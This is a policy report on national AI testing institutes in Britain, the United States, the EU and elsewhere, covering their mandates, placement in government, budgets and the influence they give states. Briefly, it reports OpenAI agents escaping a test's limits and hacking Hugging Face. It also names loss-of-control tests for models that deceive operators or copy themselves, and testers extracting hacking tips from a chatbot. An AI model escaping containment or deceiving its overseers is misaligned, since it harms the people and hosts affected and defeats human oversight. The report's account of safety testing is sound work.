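# Government AI testing and safety institutes as a source of national influence

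## What government testing bodies do and how they can give a state influence

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, studies the risks they pose and advises ministers. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. By the middle of 2024, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union had their own, under various names. These bodies are primarily meant to protect people at home, but some governments also openly seek influence abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, lists "to shape global policymaking" among its tasks.

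### Why governments wanted their own tests

These bodies test frontier models. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) quotes the British definition of a frontier model as one that can match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. A frontier model is general-purpose and can write software, explain chemistry and argue a political case. Developers train it on a huge body of data rather than building in each ability separately, so they have to try it to find out what it can do, and they can miss some of its abilities.

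Before the end of 2023, companies tested their own models and briefed officials on the risks. In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued that the state should not rely on developers "marking their own homework" because they are competing to build the best models quickest. He added that only governments can properly assess dangers to national security. A week later, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper, said that developers' tests followed no common standard of quality and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results.

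A good private auditor could meet most of these objections, except on national security. To judge whether a model's advice would really help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know how people make them, and states keep much of that knowledge secret. This is the strongest reason for having a testing body inside government, and it helps explain why the work has shifted towards weapons and hacking.

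### What a testing body does

The core of the work is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. (Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.) AISI's founding paper named four areas for early tests:

- abilities that help attackers, such as hacking or weapons chemistry
- harm to society, such as manipulation and bias
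- the strength of safeguards
- signs that people could lose control of a model, for instance an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

The UK government hoped these evaluations would give an early warning. They have no pass mark, and the government ruled out declaring any system "safe". It left release decisions to the companies and conceded that tests might not find the limits of a model's abilities.

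Besides running tests, testing bodies do research, publish guidance and cooperate with one another. Their research covers questions such as why evaluators underestimate models and how to test with secret data without leaking it. They turn what they learn into guidance that companies and other agencies can follow. They cooperate through joint tests, exchanges of findings and the international network of testing bodies (the Network). The think tank IAPS found, in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, that the bodies in Britain, the United States and Japan all had technical staff, a narrow mandate and no power to regulate. The main exception is the European Commission's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and penalise them.

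### From Bletchley to December 2026

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The newest name matches the wording of Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, and US government documents now use "SI" in place of "AI". In a notice on Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), NASA cites the same order for its own change of wording.

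- November 2023: At a summit at Bletchley Park, Britain launched AISI, and governments and companies agreed to test new models together before release, a deal that Sunak called a "landmark agreement" in City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*.
- May 2024: In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form the Network.
- August 2024: The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, by the chronology of the EA Crux Project wiki.
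- November 2024: The US and British bodies published their first joint test, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- February 2025: Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name, a change that LongtermWiki's *UK AI Safety Institute* dates.
- June 2025: The US institute became CAISI, with a new mandate set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.
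- May 2026: CAISI signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- June 2026: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for early government access.
- July 2026: Britain moved AISI from its science department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).
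- September 2026: The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).
- October 2026: The White House dropped that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).
- December 2026: CAISSI was taking comments, until 22 February 2027, on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from a model's help, as NIST, its parent agency for measurement and standards, announced.

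### What counts as influence

A state has influence when it causes another government or a company to act differently than it otherwise would have. It is hard to know what they would otherwise have done. After Britain launched AISI, so many governments set up something similar that people began to speak of a "Bletchley effect", as Mohanty and Bharadwaj report. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had alarmed all these governments at the same time, and the United States announced its institute in the same month as Britain, so several would probably have built something anyway. Britain may have had more effect on the form they chose, a small technical body without regulatory powers, though even that is hard to prove.

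By the same standard, a company's decision to postpone a release because of a foreign test result is evidence of influence, provided the company had not already planned to wait. High attendance at a summit and warm joint statements are not evidence of influence.

### Four channels

A testing body can bring its country influence through knowledge, adoption, control of access and standing.

Testing gives a government earlier *knowledge* than others have of what models can do. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the American body had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced or absent safeguards so that testers could see the underlying ability. A government can use such results to repair its own networks, warn an ally, or negotiate with information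 its counterpart lacks.

Measurements by the AI Security Institute give a rough idea of how long the advantage of knowing about an ability early lasts. The institute compared closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On hacking tasks, two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that holds, a government that sees a new hacking ability in a closed model on release day has around half a year before anyone can download a similar model. Permission to test the model before its release adds some weeks. A sign that this knowledge gave a state influence would be a dated warning or change in negotiating position that came before the ability was public and led someone else to act differently.

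*Adoption* means that others use a body's tools and standards. Designing a good test costs far more than copying one. A ministry without specialists uses what already exists, and a company that sells in many countries would rather run one set of tests than ten, so each new user makes a method harder to avoid. Users also adopt the designers' choices, including which dangers count and how much evidence is enough. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. The American body writes voluntary guidelines, has an agreement with the federal purchasing agency to support the evaluation of AI that the government buys, and works with private firms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that one of these firms, the data company Scale, released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first to come out of its partnership with CAISSI.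 A foreign test report, purchasing rule or law that relies on a method by name is strong evidence of adoption. Download counts are much weaker evidence, since a team can download a tool and never use it.

*Control of access* means deciding who sees a model, and when. The clearest case is Executive Order 14409, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in steps:

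1. Agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides whether a model is over the threshold. If so, it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to anyone else on the early list.
4. Government and developer together choose the "trusted partners" on that list.

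A power company on the list can find and fix its weak points before attackers get a comparable tool. Companies left off have to wait, as do foreign governments that want their own banks or hospitals included, and this gives Washington something to bargain with.

The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, so the scheme depends on the companies' consent. That consent may not be entirely free. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. The order also gives the NSA the decisive role, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. A state can therefore hold this channel of influence even when its main testing body does not. The influence is visible when a government's decision changes when, or whether, someone receives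 a model.

A testing body has *standing* when others accept its judgement without repeating its work. Most cannot repeat it because they lack access to the model, the staff or the secret information, so they rely on the tester's record and apparent independence. Britain began to build standing early. The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to commission a scientific report on AI risk, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and AISI housed the report's secretariat. A body's standing is visible when a government restricts a product, or a company repairs a safeguard, because of a finding it could not check.

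It is also easy to damage. IAPS collected criticisms of the institutes, including that closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more sharply that, under the American order, the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outsider in a position to catch a mistake.

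### The rival explanation

All four signs could appear even if the testing body contributed nothing. The country with the most active tests may also have a huge market, the best chips, many allies and the leading AI companies. Other governments would then follow its methods because they buy its models and depend on its protection. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, on the US government's website, comes close to this view. It says that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards", and it lists standards alongside chips and models as American exports. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to review new models before British testers saw them. The reason it quotes, "Because they're American companies", has nothing to do with the quality of anyone's tests.

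The two explanations can both be partly true. A government may have every leading developer on its soil and still not know what they have built, so a testing body can help it gain influence from an advantage it would otherwise leave unused. A few kinds of evidence help show how much influence the testing body adds.

Comparisons between countries help most when their other strengths are similar. Britain is the most instructive case because it has a strong testing body but a much smaller market than the United States or the EU. Germany also signed the Seoul statement, but had announced no dedicated body when the OECD's AI website published *AI Safety Institutes*. If developers show AISI models that they withhold from Berlin, the testing body is a plausible cause, but not the only one. Britain has close intelligence ties with Washington, and Sunak boasted of "privileged access" to companies'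 models before AISI formally existed, although the taskforce that became AISI had hired its research team by then. The AI Office is a poorer test. Its access comes from law, and developers obey that law largely because they want to sell in Europe.

Timing is a second source of evidence. If a government changes a testing body's mandate or budget while the country's market and alliances stay the same, and other states then change their behaviour, the body probably matters. Records can provide stronger evidence, such as a company crediting a repair to a flaw only the testers had found, or a foreign regulator citing a particular test result as its reason for a decision. Open disagreement with a stronger ally, as when Washington asked developers to keep their models from AISI, is perhaps the hardest test, because influence that lasts only while the ally permits it belongs mostly to the ally.

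### Three conflicts

Governments want these bodies to be open, to keep dangerous things secure and to serve national advantage. The aims get in each other's way.

In August 2026, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework under Order 14409, but it did not disclose the document or the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Secrecy makes it harder for attackers and developers to prepare for the tests. It also prevents foreign governments from adopting or checking the framework, which weakens the United States' standing.

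Good testing creates a security risk because the most informative tests use models with their safeguards removed and produce detailed records of what those models can attack. A testing body that handled these models and records carelessly would add to the danger it was set up to measure. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

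The mandate of the American testing body, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), includes promoting US competitive advantage. CAISSI is to assess American and adversary systems, guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and ensure US "dominance" of international standards. The wording is almost identical to the June 2025 text, with "SI" replacing "AI". In April 2026, under its earlier name, the center evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The measurements may have been sound, but a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia would have read them in a report from an office whose job includes helping DeepSeek's American competitors.

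## Choosing a mandate, a legal footing and a place in government

A government that sets up an AI testing body has to decide which dangers the body should look for, what it can legally demand from companies, and where in government it belongs. These decisions affect who will cooperate with it. A company may show an unreleased model to researchers but not to an inspector, and a foreign ministry may accept a measurement from a standards laboratory that it would dismiss if it came from a spy agency.

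### Safety or security

"Safety" is a broader term than "security", which usually concerns hostile people and states, such as hackers, terrorists and weapons makers. The UK government has taken AI safety to mean preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs (Rough, 2026). That definition covers a biased hiring tool as well as a model that escapes its operators' control.

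A wide mandate covers what most voters worry about, and university researchers are comfortable working with it. But it spreads a small staff thinly and draws the body into political arguments. Whether a chatbot's answer is biased depends partly on the reader, so a government office that rules on bias invites accusations of censorship. A security mandate has support across parties and makes it easier to share secret intelligence with the testers. But people harmed by discrimination or shoddy products have to look elsewhere for help, and other governments may suspect that the most useful findings will stay secret.

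In Britain, pressure for the narrower mandate came early. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reported a House of Lords committee's complaint that the government's "apocalyptic concerns" about human extinction were exaggerated and that cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation mattered more. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name. He said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which had been on the list of early tests in 2023. He also gave it a new team, run with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse.

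After the change, AISI still warned about losing control of AI, the kind of danger that the Lords committee had thought overblown. On 29 November 2026 its two directors sent *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026), an article in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, summarised the letter as warning that a new advance has sped up AI development and that the people behind it risk losing control.

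### Research or regulation, consent or compulsion

A research body asks companies for their models, reports what it finds and leaves the decision to somebody else, whereas a regulator can give orders and punish those who ignore them.

A research institute can change a test quickly, without a consultation, admit that a result is uncertain, and hear about weaknesses that a company's lawyers would keep from an inspector. But nobody has to act on its findings, which is hard to explain to the public after an accident. A regulator's findings have consequences, which show the domestic public that someone is in charge. However, its tests have to survive legal challenges, which favours established methods in a field where methods quickly become outdated. Foreign governments may also see its decisions as trade policy, especially when it penalises their companies.

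A "statutory footing" can mean a law that establishes the testing body, so that a minister cannot abolish it or change its purpose by announcement, or a law that obliges companies to cooperate. The two are often confused. South Korea has separated them. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute, while the science ministry enforces the duties on companies. Establishing the body in law mainly helps trust abroad, since a foreign partner can expect it to exist after the next election. Obliging companies to cooperate stops them from withdrawing their cooperation, but makes them somewhat less candid.

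Governments at first chose voluntary arrangements largely because they were quick to set up. Britain had an institute running within months. A bill would probably have taken a year or more, and it would have had to define "frontier model" before anybody knew how to test one.

### Where to put it

An ordinary ministry is the easiest place to put an institute because it already has a minister, a budget and an interest in the subject. But the ministry that knows most about AI usually also has the job of attracting AI companies, so voters and foreign partners have to trust it to publicise a bad result about a firm it is trying to attract.

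A testing body at the centre of government has more power over other departments. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) gives the example of Britain's Government Digital Service, founded in 2011. The service had considerable early success in putting public services online because it had the Cabinet Office behind it and could strong-arm reluctant departments. A testing body that finds a security flaw in hospital software needs that kind of backing. The drawback is that a body at the centre works close to the people with the most to lose from an embarrassing finding.

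Standards agencies have a reputation for neutrality and long-standing contacts with their foreign counterparts. But they tend to be slow and to have little access to classified information or to the people who make decisions.

Intelligence services have classified information, cleared staff and secure buildings. But outsiders cannot check their work, and an agency that breaks into foreign networks has its own use for a model that can find ways into them. An intelligence service is therefore the worst home for an institute meant to persuade other countries, though a government that only wants to protect its own networks might still choose it.

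Most governments chose a ministry or a research institute under one.

| | Host | Legal power over companies | Main task | Stated international aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | None | Testing frontier models and researching their risks | Shape global policymaking |
| US | NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency | None; works by voluntary agreement | Testing American and rival models; voluntary guidelines | US dominance of international standards |
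| EU | European Commission, communications directorate | Can demand information and penalise developers | Enforcing the AI Act; evaluating general-purpose models | Align codes and standards internationally |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None | Methods and guidance for evaluations | Keep its guidance compatible with that of other countries |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, a university centre backed by the infocomm and media authority | None | Research on testing, safe design and the origin of content | Advance the science together with other institutes |
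| South Korea | ETRI, a state research institute | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | Testing and safety research | Become a research hub for the Asia-Pacific |
| Canada | Industry department | None | Funding and directing safety research | Contribute research to the Network |
| France | INESIA, a grouping of existing agencies and laboratories under the defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry | None | Pooling evaluation and security research | Take part in the Network |
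| India | IndiaAI Mission, in the electronics and IT ministry | None | Coordinating research at universities and other partners | Represent India in international work on AI safety |
| Australia | Industry department, since early 2026 | None; advises regulators | Monitoring and testing models | Take part in the Network |
| China | No single host: an association of universities, laboratories and state institutes | None; the internet regulator separately vets public AI services | Research and exchange | Represent China in dialogue with foreign institutes |

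At least five of these institutes (the American, Japanese, Canadian, Indian and Australian) belong to ministries that also promote industry. The institutes' stated aims differ more than their places in government do. Only the United States names dominance as a goal, while most of the smaller countries say they want a role in a shared effort.

A government can build on an existing organisation and still move quickly. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Brussels think tank CFG, found that new institutions such as Britain's generally moved faster. But Singapore, which built on work dating back to 2019, had already run adversarial tests on a frontier model.

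### AISI: a research directorate with a line to the prime minister

AISI is a directorate inside a government department and has no statute of its own. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament in a written answer that its role was to build an evidence base on AI risks to inform government decisions. He added that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", which means, for example, that the regulator for medicine deals with medical AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

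This modest position has helped AISI. Some developers told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has since found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also think that AISI can act as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

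They would also like AISI to do more at home, including helping British testing firms to grow and setting requirements for the firms that government hires. This would require a political decision to widen its mandate. It would also be hard to reconcile with the role of honest broker, since foreign governments could fairly ask whether AISI's methods had become a way of selling British services. Under the proposal, the national accreditation service would certify the firms, which is a partial safeguard.

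The science department that hosted AISI ceased to exist in July 2026, in Burnham's first week as prime minister. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and the rest of AI policy was split up. Ball reports that the culture department received the government's AI incubator and the business department took over AI adoption in the wider economy. Narayan, promoted to attend cabinet as minister for AI, works for both the Cabinet Office and the business department, and Ball found it unclear how much of this work he would oversee from day to day.

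The reorganisation was disruptive. A consultant told Ball that he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department still had nowhere to go. At the end of November, AISI's website still placed it in the department that Burnham had scrapped four months earlier.

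The move gave AISI a short route to the top of government, though it partly had one already. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that until the end of September Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office set up that taskforce to drive AI strategy and unlock growth, so AISI still faces a conflict between promoting AI and testing it after the move.

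There is some evidence so far that AISI can still say uncomfortable things. Burnham's office published the directors' letter on its website the day after it was dated, under the heading AI Security Institute (2026). A government that wanted to silence its testers would be unlikely to have published it. Fischer-Nielsen noted that the letter caused surprise around the world and that it went to a government with a more lenient AI policy than the rest of Europe, though attention abroad does not yet amount to influence.

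### The American centre: from a standards agency towards the White House

NIST does measurement work and writes voluntary guidance for companies. Its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), lists research, testing, guidelines and standards, and help with applying good practice. Engineers in many countries already use NIST's methods, including its encryption standards, so it was an excellent place for an American testing body to spread its own methods from.

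That reputation suffered in 2013, when leaked documents led cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had planted a weakness in a method for generating random numbers that NIST had endorsed. NIST told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. Foreign users who remember the affair have reason to care how close the testing centre is to the security services and the president.

The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute in NIST and gave it a mandate to develop tests and guidance. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI and changed its purpose, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Under its new mandate, the office was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and to defend American companies against foreign rules. Much of the testing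 continued, but the office, which had presented itself as neutral, now had an explicit national interest in the outcome.

Its leadership then became unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. Around April, Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, head of the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

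In the autumn the agency took its third name, CAISSI, and moved closer to the president. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. That month President Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI "czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the US lead in AI. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

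These reports rely on officials' accounts rather than a published order. The Information cited a White House official and a Commerce Department official, while the Associated Press relied on two former officials who asked for anonymity. The accounts agree on the direction of the change, but one describes a planned transfer of three people and the other a less definite request to report informally. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

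Critics see the change as political interference and fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. The Associated Press report gives no example of an altered finding. Still, the centre is badly placed to resist such pressure because it has no permanent director who could refuse an instruction. It has also stopped publishing its reports, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice changes to them.

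On the more favourable reading, the centre is gaining influence. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring prominence and perhaps money, which is scarce at CAISI because its budget is about an eighth of AISI's. This reading is plausible, because a technical office several layers down in the Commerce Department can easily lose an argument with the NSA, and three of its people might have a better chance from inside the White House.

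Both readings may be right, since the three officials could gain influence over the president's decisions while the centre they left loses people and independence. A permanent director, a larger budget, or a published finding that embarrassed a leading American company would support the favourable reading. By early November there was no sign of a permanent director or such a finding.

Britain also moved its testers closer to its leader in 2026, but did so publicly. It transferred the whole institute, announced the change in a fact sheet and left two named directors in charge. Foreign officials can therefore find out whom AISI answers to, but they have to rely on anonymous sources in the press to learn the same about CAISSI. That is a poor basis for accepting CAISSI's judgement on a rival's model.

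### The AI Office: tester and regulator in one

The AI Office began as the body that would carry out the EU's AI Act. The European Commission gave it the duties of a safety institute later, when governments announced the Network. CFG called it an outlier and doubted that it could do the work of a safety institute. The Office's remit was the broadest in CFG's comparison and included encouraging innovation and the use of AI as well as enforcing the law.

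CFG's main evidence was the pace of hiring. More than 104 days after its launch, the AI Office had neither a head of its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. The American institute had hired Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, as its head of AI safety by day 74. By day 81, the British body had published a progress report and recruited well-known academics. The AI Office's slower hiring is consistent with a regulator having to follow the Commission's staffing rules. It is weaker evidence of how well a regulator can test once it has staff, and two years later it is a poor guide to the Office's abilities.

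The deeper problem is that the AI Office's power to fine companies discourages candour. An engineer who tells AISI about a flaw gets help fixing it, while one who tells the AI Office may be giving evidence to the people who decide on a fine. Companies are likely to supply what the law requires and be careful about sharing anything more. CFG suggested leaving enforcement to the AI Office and giving risk assessment to a new scientific institution, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The AI Act goes a small way in that direction by letting a panel of independent experts alert the Office to serious risks.

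In return, the AI Office does not depend on a company's goodwill and can act on what it finds without first persuading another department. Voters in the EU can hold the Commission responsible if it knew of a danger and did nothing. Developers everywhere have to take the AI Office's findings seriously. But most of the developers it supervises are American, and the American testing body has instructions to oppose foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. Even a careful measurement by the AI Office can therefore become an issue in a trade dispute.

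### Should AISI have statutory powers?

British MPs have worried about AISI's dependence on developers' consent almost from the start. In 2024 the Commons science committee took up reports that the institute could not access some models that developers had agreed to submit (Computer Weekly). The committee asked only that the next government publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, and be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers they needed (Wired-Gov). Labour then won the election on a promise of binding rules for the companies making the most powerful models. CFG thought at the time that such rules might weaken AISI's relationships with developers, or might simply stop companies from backing out of their commitments.

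Two years later, Britain still had no such law. In a Lords debate in June 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Harper defended the existing approach (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation, and opposed a single AI regulator.

Events that summer made the position harder to defend. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for new legislation and a single AI regulator with "the teeth" to enforce it. In late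 September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. AISI regained access after 17 days, but it had no legal means of insisting on it.

On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary", but added that the government would not look to law alone. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He used the comparison to argue for expert institutions, but it supports statutory powers equally well. Parliament gave the first four inspectors the right to enter mills, and AISI has no equivalent power.

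The next day the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then representatives of four large developers, and finally AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). By then AISI was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew, according to Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026). The committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November and listed ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, of any duty to report incidents, and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The report notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

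The same committee says that voluntary cooperation has made AISI's work possible and that Britain must protect that cooperation. Parliament could legislate and still protect it by requiring developers to give AISI access while leaving penalties to another regulator, much as South Korea separates its institute from the enforcing ministry. If AISI itself became the regulator, it would have the AI Office's problem getting candour from developers, without the EU's market to make up for it. A statute could also protect AISI from a future prime minister who disliked its letters, but none of the committee's ten headings covers this.

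The hardest objection to a legal requirement is that its reach would be limited. The committee itself notes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could require a company to show AISI a model before offering it to British customers, but could not easily require this before a launch in California. A developer facing both a British law and a request from the White House might release the model in Britain later. The law's force would then depend on how much the company wanted to sell in Britain from the first day.

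## Building the staff, money and equipment

A government gains little from a right to see new models if it cannot test them. Testing takes skilled researchers, computing power, secure premises, test software, and links to people who understand hacking, biology and intelligence.

The researchers matter most, because a model's performance depends on the tools and instructions it gets, and testers have to try many set-ups to find out what it can do. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that has costed the US centre's work, notes that they also have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to tell whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. An inexperienced team would probably just report the score. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports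 that AISI's specialists took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A weaker team might have given up after two hours and reported that the safeguards held.

### What a government can buy, borrow or share

Computing power is fairly easy to buy. The Institute for Progress thinks a fully equipped American centre needs $84 million a year. A little under $6 million of that is for computing, which the institute sets at 8% of staff and overhead costs. The share is small partly because testers mostly run finished models, which takes far less computing than training them. A government can also let its testers use public research computers. DSIT (2026), the British science department that hosted AISI until July, reported a £1 billion commitment to expand the country's AI research computing twentyfold.

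Test software costs almost nothing to share, and AISI already gives away its own, Inspect. Specialists are harder to share, but an institute can borrow them. In the United States, other agencies can lend the centre staff without charge, and universities can lend theirs temporarily. The Institute for Progress expects the centre to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the homeland security and energy departments, which already employ the experts.

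Staff who can work with secret information take much longer to find. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. But the usual security clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten or more. A recruit who is new to the country may therefore wait years to see the intelligence needed to make a weapons test realistic. AISI partly solved this problem by hiring people who already had intelligence contacts. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the first half of 2026, had been the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency.

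### Budgets and headcounts

Published budgets cover different periods, which makes some comparisons misleading. The New York Times compared £360 million for AISI with about $10 million for its American counterpart, a ratio of almost 50 to 1, but the American sum covers one year and the British sum covers several. DSIT's budget for the four years to March 2030 included £240 million for AISI, or £60 million a year. That is about eight times the American centre's annual budget, or about five times if one counts a loan the centre received from a federal technology fund.

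In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI without specifying a period. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put this at $161 million, and the British figures below use the same exchange rate. The figures for the EU, Canada and Singapore are founding allocations rather than current budgets. They come from CFG's 2024 comparison and OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*. OMFIF could find no published figure for Japan.

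| | Published funding | In US dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £240m | $322m | April 2026 to March 2030 |
| UK, addition | £120m | $161m | Announced October 2026, no period given |
| US | $10m from Congress and about half of a $10m loan | $15m | Year to September 2026 |
| EU | €46.5m | About $50m | Set-up funding, 2024 |
| Canada | C$50m | $36m | Five years from 2024 |
| Singapore | S$50m | $37m | Set-up grant, 2022 |
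| Japan | Undisclosed in June 2024 | – | – |

The American figure may rise. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in June 2026, includes a request to increase the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The request had support in the White House, whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told Congress in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). A draft bill in the House of Representatives would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*. Congress would still have to vote the money each year, because authorisation only sets a ceiling.

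The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, lists about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. AISI's budget of £60 million a year therefore comes to at most about $800,000 per technical employee. Much of this money goes instead to policy and operations staff and to outside researchers. AISI's Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as intended, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams. However, any public computers that AISI uses may be paid for from another organisation's budget. Spending per employee also doesn't measure how good the technical staff are.

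AISI's budget comes to about $400,000 for each of its 200 staff. The Institute for Progress's plan for the American centre works out at roughly $450,000 a head, including overheads, contractors and computing. AISI's larger budget therefore reflects many more staff rather than higher spending per person. At $450,000 each, the American centre's $15 million would pay for about 33 people, though NIST's budget slides give no headcount to check this against.

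Even the $84 million plan may budget too little. The Institute for Progress assumes that a set of tests can run for many years without a major update, so engineers can move on to other work. That seems optimistic because models are improving so quickly. Once every new model passes a test, evaluators learn little from it and someone has to build a harder one.

All these budgets are tiny compared with the resources of a leading developer. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. A valuation gives only a rough idea of what a company can afford to spend, but selling new shares worth 1% of that valuation would raise $9 billion, enough to run AISI for more than a century at £60 million a year.

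### Hiring people who could earn far more

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there, according to The New York Times.

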